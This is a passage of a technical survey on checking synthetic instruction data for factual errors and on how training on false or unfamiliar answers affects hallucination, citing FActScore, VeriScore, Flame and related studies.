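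Here $P(a \mid q, d)$ is the model's confidence in answer $a$ given question $q$ and document $d$, and $P(a \mid q)$ is its confidence given the question alone. The filter keeps the answer if $\Delta > 0$. Suppose a model gives "5,895 metres" a probability of 0.70 as the height of Kilimanjaro without the document and 0.95 with it. Then $\Delta$ is +0.25, so the filter keeps the answer. If the model's confidence in "Kibo" as the highest cone falls from 0.80 to 0.75 because the document never mentions Kibo, the filter rejects that answer.

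To test the filter, expert annotators judged whether each of 100 answers was faithful to its source. Precision is the share of kept answers that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful answers that the filter kept.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Confidence difference | 0.95 | 0.71 |

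The gain in precision is easier to judge in numbers of answers than in shares. Of the 100 answers, 86 were faithful and 14 were not. The confidence filter must have kept about 61 faithful answers and 3 unfaithful ones, so it discarded about 25 faithful answers to remove 11 unfaithful ones. GPT-4 kept about 42 faithful answers and 5 unfaithful ones. The difference in precision between the two therefore rests on two or three answers, and another sample could easily reverse it. The difference in recall is more convincing because it rests on about 19 answers.

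The formula may explain why the filter loses good answers. If a model is already almost certain of an answer, the document can barely raise that confidence, and a tiny drop is enough for rejection. The filter may therefore reject well-known facts even when the document states them plainly. It can also keep answers that contain errors. If a long answer matches the document in nine details and invents a tenth, the document will probably still make the answer more likely overall, so $\Delta$ will be positive. The filter tests only whether the document makes the answer more likely, whereas an entailment model is meant to test whether the document is sufficient to establish it.

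It does have a practical advantage, because it needs only the probabilities from an open model, not a paid commercial model or training data for a checker.

### Document checks in 2026

Several 2026 pipelines use a general language model for this check instead of an entailment model. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (Bashir, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) generated question-answer pairs about German law from statutes. A reviewer model received each pair with only its source statute, and rejected the pair if the question couldn't be answered from the statute, if the answer brought in outside law or assumptions, or if the pair repeated another. It kept 23,905 of 31,777 pairs (75%).

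That yield isn't an error rate, because many of the rejections were for repetition. Bashir and colleagues also report that all 441 questions requiring several sections of the law passed, which they interpret as a sign that the reviewer mostly removes noise. The reviewer could just as well be bad at finding mistakes in the hardest questions, and it is difficult to tell which explanation is right without human labels.

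One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell a fair inference from an assumption. Under the statute, possession passes to the heir. A client asks whether he must wait for court proceedings before he can access his late brother's belongings, and the answer is that he need not. This may well be a fair inference, but the quoted sentence does not mention courts, so a strict reader could call it an assumption.

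Fine-tuning on the filtered pairs raised the score of Google's Gemma 3 12B on open questions about the German civil code from 36.8% to 76.4%, as graded by a judge model. Fine-tuning on a simpler, unfiltered dataset raised it to 46.6%. The difference can't all be attributed to the filter, because the two datasets also used different prompts and types of question.

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) limits made-up facts by requiring at least 80% of each answer to be text copied from a web document. It fits about 18 million templates, drawn from real users' queries, to these documents, producing over a billion question-answer pairs. For each excerpt, the generator writes only the first and last words, and a program pastes in the rest. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters then scores each pair from 1 to 5, and only those with a 4 or 5 stay. The scale mainly describes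 how well the answer addresses the question, although Patel and colleagues say that in practice the filter also removes answers the document doesn't support. Copying doesn't ensure that the excerpt answers the question, and it reproduces any mistakes in the document.

*S³-R1* (2026), which generates questions for training search agents, tests the question instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro first answers each question from the source documents, to check that they contain an answer. It then answers the question again from 40 documents that a keyword search returns, to check that an agent could find the answer.

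Document checks have also become a standard software feature. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for making training data, can read a PDF, generate questions and answers, and check each answer against the section it came from. Its example code sets the threshold for this check at 0.7. Another example uses a separate judge model so that the generator doesn't score its own answers leniently. Such a check needs a record of which section the generator used. According to *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), the major libraries for generating data do not keep one, so a later check has to search for a likely passage.

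### Where the check breaks down

Many checkers can process only a short text at a time. In their tests, Tang and colleagues split documents into chunks of about 350 to 500 tokens or words, depending on the checker, and scored each claim by its highest score on any one chunk. A filter that works this way can reject a correct claim when the evidence is spread across chunks. For example, if the stadium's old capacity is on page 2 of a report and the renovation is on page 9, neither chunk alone supports a capacity of 3,000. MiniCheck learned to combine sentences, but only sentences that it receives together. Tang and colleagues note that their benchmark does not test evidence that lies far apart or in different documents.

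**Long documents.** Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers, including a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and scored the summary sentence against each one. They then repeated this with one or two neighboring sentences added on either side of each retrieved sentence.

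On the court judgments, adding two neighbors raised the average score for the same summaries from 0.47 to 0.60 with MiniCheck and from 0.36 to 0.64 with AlignScore, another checker. With a threshold of 0.5, the number of neighbors could therefore determine whether the same answer enters the training data.

The results on the stories are worse. Experts wrote these summaries, so most of the sentences are presumably true to the source, yet MiniCheck's average score was between 0.11 and 0.19. Even with an average of 0.19, at most 38% of a typical summary's sentences could have reached 0.5. On both the stories and the judgments, scores were lowest for broad statements that resemble many parts of the text. On the computer science papers, many checkers showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because several papers repeat the same point. A filter with this weakness would remove answers about a story's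 theme while keeping answers about minor details, such as the color of a spaceship.

**Different wording.** Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing their meaning, using methods such as paraphrase and logically equivalent negation. A reliable checker should give both versions the same score, but all six checkers changed their scores at least somewhat. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, though it had trouble with negations, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased. Some of these changes may be justified, because the rewrites were checked for meaning only automatically, not by human readers. If the effect is real, filtering will tend to keep answers that stay close to the document's wording, and a model trained on them may learn to copy text when it should explain it.

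Checking the stadium claim requires doubling 1,500, and checking a claim against a table can take more steps. If a table lists Kibo at 5,895 metres and Mawenzi, another of Kilimanjaro's cones, at 5,149, the claim that Kibo is 746 metres higher is correct. But 746 appears nowhere in the table, so a checker has to find both rows and subtract. If a chunk boundary separates the rows from the column headings, the checker may not be able to tell that the numbers are heights. A short program that does the subtraction is a better check for such claims than an entailment model.

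**A false source.** Even a perfect entailment filter would keep "Kenya" and discard "Tanzania" as the location of Kilimanjaro, because the passage wrongly places the mountain in Kenya. The confidence filter has the same fault. A model that has learned the correct location will give "Kenya" a very low probability without the passage and a much higher one with it, so the false answer gets an especially large $\Delta$. A statute book is a fairly safe source, as long as the law hasn't changed since the developers downloaded it. For web pages, a filter needs evidence from another source.

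## Checking facts when there is no source document

Most instruction data have no source document to check against. GPT-3 generated Self-Instruct's answers from the task alone, and Gemini generated Hosen's study-abroad advice from filled-in templates. A checker for such data needs another source of evidence.

The amount of evidence a checker needs depends on the type of error. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) sort errors into six types and illustrate them with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi. A wrong birthday is an entity error, which one reliable page is enough to correct. "Messi is known for his famous airplane kick" is an invention, so a checker has to search several sources and infer from the lack of evidence that the claim is made up. The statement that Messi likes singing to his family may be true,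 but no public source settles it. The other three types are wrong relations (such as the claim that Messi acquired his club), sentences that the evidence directly contradicts, and opinions.

Student annotators found at least one of these errors in 60% to 70% of the answers from each of three models released in 2023. Nearly half of the errors were entity errors, which are the easiest kind to check by looking up the facts.

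### Looking up each claim

The usual method starts by splitting the answer into atomic claims. A search then retrieves passages about each claim, and a model decides whether the passages support it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this into a score, the share of claims in answer $y$ that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

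The sentence "Kilimanjaro, a dormant volcano in Kenya, rises 5,895 metres above sea level, and its highest cone is Kibo" makes four claims. A good encyclopedia supports three of them but places the mountain in Tanzania, so the sentence scores 0.75. It would also score 0.75 against the faulty passage from earlier, but the unsupported claim would be the one about Kibo.

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, which Min and colleagues tested. Equal weighting is a bad assumption for medical instruction data, because an answer with nine correct minor claims and one wrong dose scores 0.9.

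Missing evidence can also make a claim look false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were marked that way because Wikipedia lacked something it would be expected to include, such as an actress's part in a film. Three more were annotation errors, and in one Wikipedia contradicted itself. A filter that rejects claims whenever it finds no evidence for them will therefore remove some true ones, probably most often on obscure subjects. Models also make the most mistakes on these subjects. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Accuracy also fell towards the end of each biography, so checking only an answer's opening sentences would overestimate its accuracy.

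**Claims that nobody can check.** Instruction data contain much more than biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows that an earlier method, SAFE, extracts claims from everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims raise an answer's score and opinions lower it, and neither change has much to do with accuracy.

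VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, skipping opinions, fiction and advice. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor uses the surrounding sentences to replace "he" or "the film" with a name. GPT-4's biographies contained about 2.1 verifiable claims per sentence, its answers to ordinary chat prompts 0.9, and its short stories 0.03.

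VeriScore skips advice, which makes its score fairer but means that a filter using it can miss bad advice. For example, Self-Instruct's instructions for tying shoelaces are wrong and useless, but they contain no event or state to look up, so VeriScore would have almost nothing to check.

VeriScore sends each claim to Google as a query, and a model reads the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results. Human annotators did the same job for 320 claims:

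| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Search results support the claim | 176 | 55% |
| Search results contradict it | 9 | 3% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42% |

How a filter treats inconclusive claims matters more here than anything else. Song and colleagues group them with contradicted claims as "unsupported", and a filter built on this rule would reject 144 of the 320 claims. *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts unverifiable answers as free of hallucination in its evaluation, and that rule would reject nine of the 320. The first rule discards many true claims, while the second lets through inventions like the airplane kick, which search results seldom contradict.

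Many inconclusive claims connect facts. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but a few excerpts are not enough to confirm that the victory strengthened the reputation.

Mistakes also arise before the search, when the checker extracts claims from an answer. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an answer about rainforests says that unpredictable weather can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted the claim "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and marked it as unsupported, although the original answer was fine.

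Xu and colleagues try to improve the search by training a model to write a separate query for each claim. When they used the claims themselves as queries instead, their overall F1 score for detecting hallucinations fell by 4.8 points. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are faulty with the share of faulty items that the method flags.) The full system classified 74% of answers correctly on a test set of 1,000 English and Chinese answers, and 81% on 206 Chinese ones. The system is useful for finding suspicious answers, but as a filter it would still make many mistakes on a large dataset.

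**Short answers.** FActScore has no penalty for leaving things out, so "Kilimanjaro is a mountain" scores a perfect 1. VeriScore combines the supported share $P$ with a measure of how much the answer covers:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the median number of claims in answers from the same domain. If $K$ is 4, the one-claim answer has $P = 1$ and $R = 0.25$, so its $F_1$ is 0.4. The longer Kilimanjaro sentence scores 0.75 despite its error. Penalizing short answers makes sense for comparing models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore for that purpose, now run with GPT-5. If used as a filter, VeriScore could throw out a correct one-line answer to a question that needed only one line.

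**Cost.** Looking everything up is expensive. An average answer of 14 sentences gave VeriScore 23 claims to check, which meant 14 model calls to extract them, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them. These are the published costs for one answer:

| Check | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| People check a biography against Wikipedia (Min and colleagues) | $4 |
| One person marks errors by type (Mishra and colleagues) | $3.50, about 10 minutes |
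| VeriScore with commercial models (Song and colleagues) | about $2.60 |
| VeriScore, time only (Rajendhran and colleagues) | about 104 seconds |
| VeriFastScore, time only (Rajendhran and colleagues) | about 23 seconds |

Checking answers can easily cost more than generating them. Generating Alpaca's 52,000 answers cost less than $500. At $2.60 each, checking them would come to about $135,000, though the actual cost would have been much lower because Alpaca's answers average 44 words, while Song and colleagues' test answers averaged about 40 sentences.

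VeriFastScore saves time by searching once per sentence and then extracting and verifying all the claims in a single call to an 8-billion-parameter model. Its scores for whole answers correlate well with VeriScore's (0.80), but the two agree less closely on individual claims. VeriFastScore reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% the opposite verdict and missed 15%. The comparison used VeriScore's verdicts as the standard, so these figures measure agreement between the two checkers, not accuracy.

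Rajendhran and colleagues also ran VeriScore on five models' answers to factual prompts from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. The answers contained 20 claims on average, and VeriScore marked 41% of all claims as unsupported. If each claim's chance of being unsupported were independent of the others, a filter that required every claim to pass would keep fewer than one 20-claim answer in 30,000. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the worse answers, so more answers would pass than this estimate suggests, but a developer would almost certainly have to accept some unsupported claims or handle them individually.

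### Judging with and without a reference

A check that takes less work is to give a judge model the question and answer, with or without a reference text, and ask whether the answer is accurate. Min and colleagues measured how much the reference matters by having ChatGPT judge atomic claims, first from memory and then with retrieved Wikipedia passages. The table shows the average share of claims that each method accepted.

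| Biographies written by | Human annotators | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT checked facts from memory, it accepted almost twice as many of InstructGPT's claims as the human annotators did. It was most lenient on the biographies that needed the most filtering, those from the two models without a search engine. A current model would know more than ChatGPT but would still have gaps on obscure subjects.

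Passages did not help every judge. Humans accepted 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, while a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model accepted 49.6% from memory and 56.6% with passages. Adding a second test based on word probabilities lowered LLaMA's figure to 41.1%. Min and colleagues found that LLaMA with both passages and this test was often closer than ChatGPT on the total, but that ChatGPT was more accurate on individual claims. LLaMA's false acceptances and false rejections cancelled out, whereas most of ChatGPT's mistakes were false acceptances. Errors that cancel out are acceptable when estimating a dataset's overall error rate, but not when filtering, because a filter has to judge each item correctly.

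A human-written text can also serve as the reference. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, tested this by splitting 200 passages of web text in two and having a model write a continuation of each first part. Three judge models then labelled each continuation as containing no hallucination, a possible one or a definite one. In one of the two conditions compared, the judges also saw the passage's real second part and were told to treat it as accurate. The table shows how often each judge found a definite hallucination with the prompt that Tan and colleagues finally chose.

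| Judge | Real text, no reference | Model's text, no reference | Model's text, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 43.4% | 62.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.0% | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.0% | 9.5% | 24.7% |

Tan and colleagues conclude from reading the outputs by hand that the reference improved the judgments. They give no accuracy figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The table shows that judges became stricter, but not whether they became more accurate. Some of GPT-4o's extra 19 points presumably come from errors it had missed before. Others may come from harmless differences, since a continuation can depart from the original without saying anything false.

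Judging without a reference can be unreliable, as the first column shows. On the same human-written text, one judge flagged definite hallucinations in a fifth of the passages and another flagged none. Changing the prompt's wording affected the results even more than providing the reference. With the reference, GPT-4o flagged 94% of the model's continuations under the strictest prompt and 44% under the most lenient.

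### Agreement between several answers

Another approach needs no outside evidence. The generator answers the same question several times, and the filter keeps an answer only if it recurs often enough. In a variant, a model that can't see the original answer writes a new one, and the filter drops the item if the two disagree. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues built a pipeline for medical questions that did this eight times per question.

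Agreement among a model's answers is some evidence that they are right, because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one, so a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. One of Tan and colleagues' models solved 52% of the problems in MATH500, a standard math test, with a single attempt, and 63% when they took the most common of eight answers. On the harder OlympiadBench, the figures were 20% and 27%, so the most common answer was still wrong on almost three-quarters of the problems. A filter could require all eight answers to match, but it would keep fewer examples.

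As with those medical questions, the method fails when the generator keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a generator has learned from old web pages that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, and gives that answer 80% of the time. The wrong answer wins a majority vote 94% of the time with five independent samples, and more than 99.9% of the time with 25. Taking more samples shows more reliably what the generator usually says, which helps only if that answer is true. Xu and colleagues likewise object that checks based on repeated sampling may inherit the original model's biases and gaps in knowledge. Sampling from a second model helps only if that model doesn't share the mistake.

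Filtering by agreement also rejects good answers to open questions. "State one fact about Kilimanjaro" has many correct answers, and five samples might each give a different one. Two correct long answers rarely use the same words, so a filter has to compare them claim by claim, which brings back the extra work and mistakes of claim extraction.

### Running the code, checking the sum

Some answers can be checked exactly. *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) reports an Alpaca item that gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4. The written working correctly adds the numbers to get 34, but then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. A one-line program is certain to catch this error, while a judge model that reads the answer superficially might accept it because the working looks neat.

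For programming tasks, the filter runs the code on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. Both checks need correct answers to compare against, but a problem that a model has just invented has no known solution, so developers often use a vote among several attempts instead. This vote has the same problems as other checks based on agreement, as *X-Coder*'s empty test results suggest.

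Sometimes a checker can test an answer without knowing the solution. Tan and colleagues trained a model to assess its own mathematical work, and in one example it had found $x = \sqrt{3}/3$ for the equation

$$\sin\left(\tan^{-1} x + \cot^{-1}\tfrac{1}{x}\right) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Substituting that value back in gives about 0.87, not 1/3, so the model correctly rejected its own answer. In another example, it checked its answer to a polynomial problem by repeating the same solution, got the same wrong number and judged it correct. A check is more useful when it uses a different method from the original solution.

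In general, the model's own verdicts are a poor substitute for an exact test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it accepted 95.5% of its correct solutions but caught only 45.3% of the wrong ones. On OlympiadBench, it caught 80.6% of the wrong ones. On graduate-level science questions, which it had not been trained to judge, its verdicts were close to chance.

Even a perfect test of the result covers only part of the training example. A response can contain the right number but faulty reasoning, or a working program but a false explanation of why it works, and the trained model learns from the reasoning and explanation too.

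### Scores from the training run

During fine-tuning, a model assigns a probability to every token of each target answer. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether low probabilities indicate errors in the answer. Their method requires only a model trained on the whole dataset, including the faulty items, and doesn't need a search engine, judge or second answer.

They compared four scores, and the best on average was the simplest, the average probability:

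$$P_\mu = -\frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{e,l}$$

Here $E$ is the number of passes through the data, $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_{e,l}$ is the probability the model gave to token $l$ during pass $e$. Because of the minus sign, less probable answers get higher scores. An answer whose tokens average 0.2 in the first pass and 0.4 in the second scores −0.3, so it ranks as more suspicious than one that averages 0.5 and then 0.7, which scores −0.6.

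Weber-Genzel and colleagues needed items with known errors to test the scores. They took 300 Alpaca items that were missing from the cleaned version of the dataset and paired each with the most similar item in the cleaned version. Three of the researchers then judged, without knowing which was which, whether one item in the pair was clearly worse. They kept only the pairs on which all three agreed after discussion, which gave 146 faulty items and 173 sound ones.

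The measure of success is average precision. It is computed by going down the ranking from the most suspicious item, recording at each faulty item the share of items so far that are faulty, and averaging those shares. If a list of four items has errors in first and third place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 83%. A random ranking scores roughly the proportion of faulty items in the list.

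On the Alpaca items, the average probability reached 55.4%, against 45.1% by chance. The six error categories, which the team drew up while annotating, gave very different results:

| Category | Examples | Faulty Alpaca items | Average precision | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Empty answer; code in place of the requested number | 13 | 62.6% | 37.0% |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | False fact; wrong sum; answer that will go out of date | 14 | 55.7% | 29.8% |
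| Noise | Leftover placeholder; instruction repeated in the answer | 77 | 49.8% | 48.4% |
| Underspecified input | Request to average numbers that are missing | 13 | 72.2% | 48.0% |
| Model-modality mismatch | Request that needs an image or a web browser | 29 | 61.5% | 50.9% |
| Formatting | Missing spaces | 0 | – | – |

The result for factual errors was almost twice the chance level, but it rests on only 14 items, and a few of them in different places could change the figure a lot. The category also covers arithmetic and answers that go out of date, so it may contain fewer than 14 plainly false statements. The result for the noise category, which makes up more than half of the faulty items, was hardly better than chance.

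The overall figure of 55.4% also somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried four sizes of T5, a family of language models from Google, and this figure comes from the smallest, which happened to do best on Alpaca. The other three scored between 48.9% and 53.1%, and someone with a new, unlabelled dataset couldn't know in advance which size to pick. On another dataset, where the team had planted artificial errors such as swapped answers, the method scored 84.3%, against 50.0% by chance. Planted errors like these are much easier to find than the ones a generator makes naturally.

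Probability scores are likely to give only modest results on false statements, because text to which a model assigns a low probability is often true. "Kibo" is a rare word, so a small model may give it a low probability even in a correct answer about Kilimanjaro. "Dar es Salaam" is a familiar continuation after "The capital of Tanzania is", so it may get a high probability although it is wrong. A low probability can also mean that the answer is unusually phrased, that the question has many good answers, or that the model has never learned the fact.

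Averaging token probabilities also hides errors. If every token in a 40-token answer has a probability of 0.8, replacing one with a wrong number that has a probability of 0.05 lowers the average only to 0.78. Scoring the answer by its lowest token probability would expose the number. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried that score too, but it stayed within about six points of chance on Alpaca for every model size, probably because most answers of any length contain at least one low-probability token.

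The scores take little computation, so they may still be useful for choosing which items a person should read first. They are poor at catching mistakes that the generator makes often. Each time a mistake is repeated in the dataset, training raises the probability the model assigns to it, so by the later passes a common falsehood can look safer than a correct fact that appears only once.

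## What false and unfamiliar answers do to the model trained on them

An item of instruction data can make the trained model less accurate in two ways. First, it can teach the model a falsehood. If the target answer wrongly puts Kilimanjaro in Kenya, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to answer "Kenya" when asked where the mountain is. Second, it can teach the model to answer questions about facts it didn't learn in pre-training. Suppose the target answer correctly names Kibo as Kilimanjaro's highest cone, but the model never learned the cones' names in pre-training. The item can't teach the model to recall a fact it hasn't stored. It may instead teach the model to answer questions about a volcano's cones with a confident name, and the model may then make up names for the cones of other volcanoes.

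A perfect fact-checker would remove the Kenya answer and keep the Kibo answer. Whether the Kibo answer does harm depends on what the model had already learned before being trained on it, and that information isn't in any source document or search engine.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the second harm in a talk in 2023. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he pictured a pre-trained model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. If the data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to give correct answers. If the data contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer "Solo" isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer without knowing.

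Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argues that training a model on an answer it doesn't know can have two results. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, as developers want it to, and learn to make things up. Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. If the input includes a document that contains the answer, the model can learn to find it there, whether or not the fact is new to it. A faithful answer to a question about a supplied document is therefore fairly safe to train on, even if the subject is obscure.

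Data written by another model are especially prone to this problem, because the generator's knowledge differs from the trained model's. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* gives the example of Alpaca, in which a much larger model wrote the answers used to train LLaMA 7B. There may be thousands of items that the generator could answer but LLaMA could not. Goldberg adds that, conversely, if the generator declined a question that the trained model could answer, the trained model may learn to withhold answers.

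Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Fine-tuning examples can show a model how to express uncertainty but not when, because the people or models writing them can't tell which facts it has already learned. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones could teach it when to express uncertainty. This depends on the reward measuring truth, and Schulman acknowledged that human raters tend to reward whatever sounds right.

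In 2023 little data supported this argument, and readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it should update the graph as well as the function that reads it. The model would then learn that the film is called "Solo". Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which fine-tuned models hallucinated less than the models they started from. Later experiments provide evidence on both objections.

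### Flame: more accurate data, less accurate model

In a pilot experiment in *Flame*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved passages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set, then scored the copies' biographies of 183 other people with FActScore, the share of supported claims.

They then added preference training, which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. For the copy trained on its own biographies, the model generated both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. For the other copy, the retrieval-aided answer was preferred over the one from memory.

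| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, no fine-tuning | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| With retrieved passages, no fine-tuning | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-aided biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, own answers only | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
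| Preference training, retrieval-aided answers preferred | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The retrieval-aided biographies were far more accurate, yet they produced the less accurate model. After fine-tuning alone, the difference is 2.2 points, which could be chance with 183 biographies. After preference training, it is 18 points, which is much too large to be chance. The comparison isn't quite even, because FActScore was used both to select the better model's training pairs and to grade the result. But the model trained on the retrieval-aided biographies also did badly by its own standard, falling from 35.7 to 23.5.

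The counts of claims are more informative than the scores. The two fine-tuned models made almost the same number of correct claims per biography, but the one trained on better data made about two more wrong ones. Training to prefer retrieval-aided answers then added roughly eleven more wrong claims per biography and slightly reduced the number of correct ones. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to write in as much detail as the retrieval-aided answers without having the documents they were based on.

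Lin and colleagues turned this into a recipe for general instruction data, using Llama-2 70B and 3,200 instructions with human answers:

1. A model sorts the instructions into those that need a factual answer, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
2. The second group keeps its human answers. For the first group, the pre-trained model writes ten answers of its own, guided by five similar instructions with their human answers.
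3. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model writes four answers to each of a further set of instructions, and the usual preference training follows. For factual instructions there is an extra pair, made up of the answers with the highest and lowest share of correct claims according to a retrieval-based checker.

| Llama-2 70B | FActScore on biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
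| Before fine-tuning, prompted with five examples | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Human answers, then standard preference training | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Full recipe | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

When the model's own answers replaced the human answers to factual instructions only, the trained model made seven fewer wrong claims per biography and about one fewer correct claim. A judge model found it just as helpful as the model trained only on human answers, preferring it 51.2% of the time. This required sorting the factual instructions from the rest, because the preference rate fell to 48.1% when the model's own answers replaced the human ones for every instruction.

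The fine-tuning step helped less consistently on the other two test sets. On the factual instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test of helpfulness, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.4, but on the third set it stayed about the same (54.4 and 54.2). The full recipe beat the standard pipeline on all three sets.

These results counter the InstructGPT objection, at least for biographies, where ordinary fine-tuning on human answers lowered accuracy by more than eight points. They also cast some doubt on Schulman's remedy. Standard preference training, which Lin and colleagues used as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, reduced accuracy because it rewarded long, detailed answers. Accuracy improved when they added a reward for correct claims.

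Much of the recipe's effect comes from the model writing less about obscure subjects. The standard model wrote a detailed biography of the actress Marianne McAndrew with many errors, while the *Flame* model wrote a short one. Both models gave plenty of mostly correct detail about Ji Sung, a better-known actor.

However, Lin and colleagues did not measure which claims Llama already knew. They inferred that the human and retrieval-aided answers contained unfamiliar facts, but those answers also differed in style and length. Testing the explanation requires sorting the facts by familiarity before training.

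### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a model each question many times before fine-tuning, sorted the facts by how reliably it recalled them, and varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned unknown facts slowly. Once it had learned them, it made more mistakes on questions it used to get right, though stopping training early avoided most of these mistakes. It also made more mistakes on kinds of facts that were not in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as support for Schulman's view.

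The first objection to Schulman was therefore half right. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but the damage appears as the model learns them.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt the experiment with short questions, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is written in. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly every time and unknown if it never did, and they left out the rest. The training set had 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the model on a separate set of known facts that it never trained on.

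Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts within the first two passes through the data, as it picked up the question format. Held-out accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
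| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

The second row is the control, in which fine-tuning alone did no such damage. The third comes from a run that updated only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between words. That model received the same 16,000 examples, including the unknown facts, but hardly learned the new facts and kept nearly all the old ones. Unfamiliar answers therefore caused the loss only when the model learned them. Self-distillation, which adds a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier snapshot of itself, let the model learn the new facts with a drop of about 2 points from the peak.

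Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below their controls, which were trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell further on facts that a model recalled only some of the time, dropping from about 64% to 43% in the small model.

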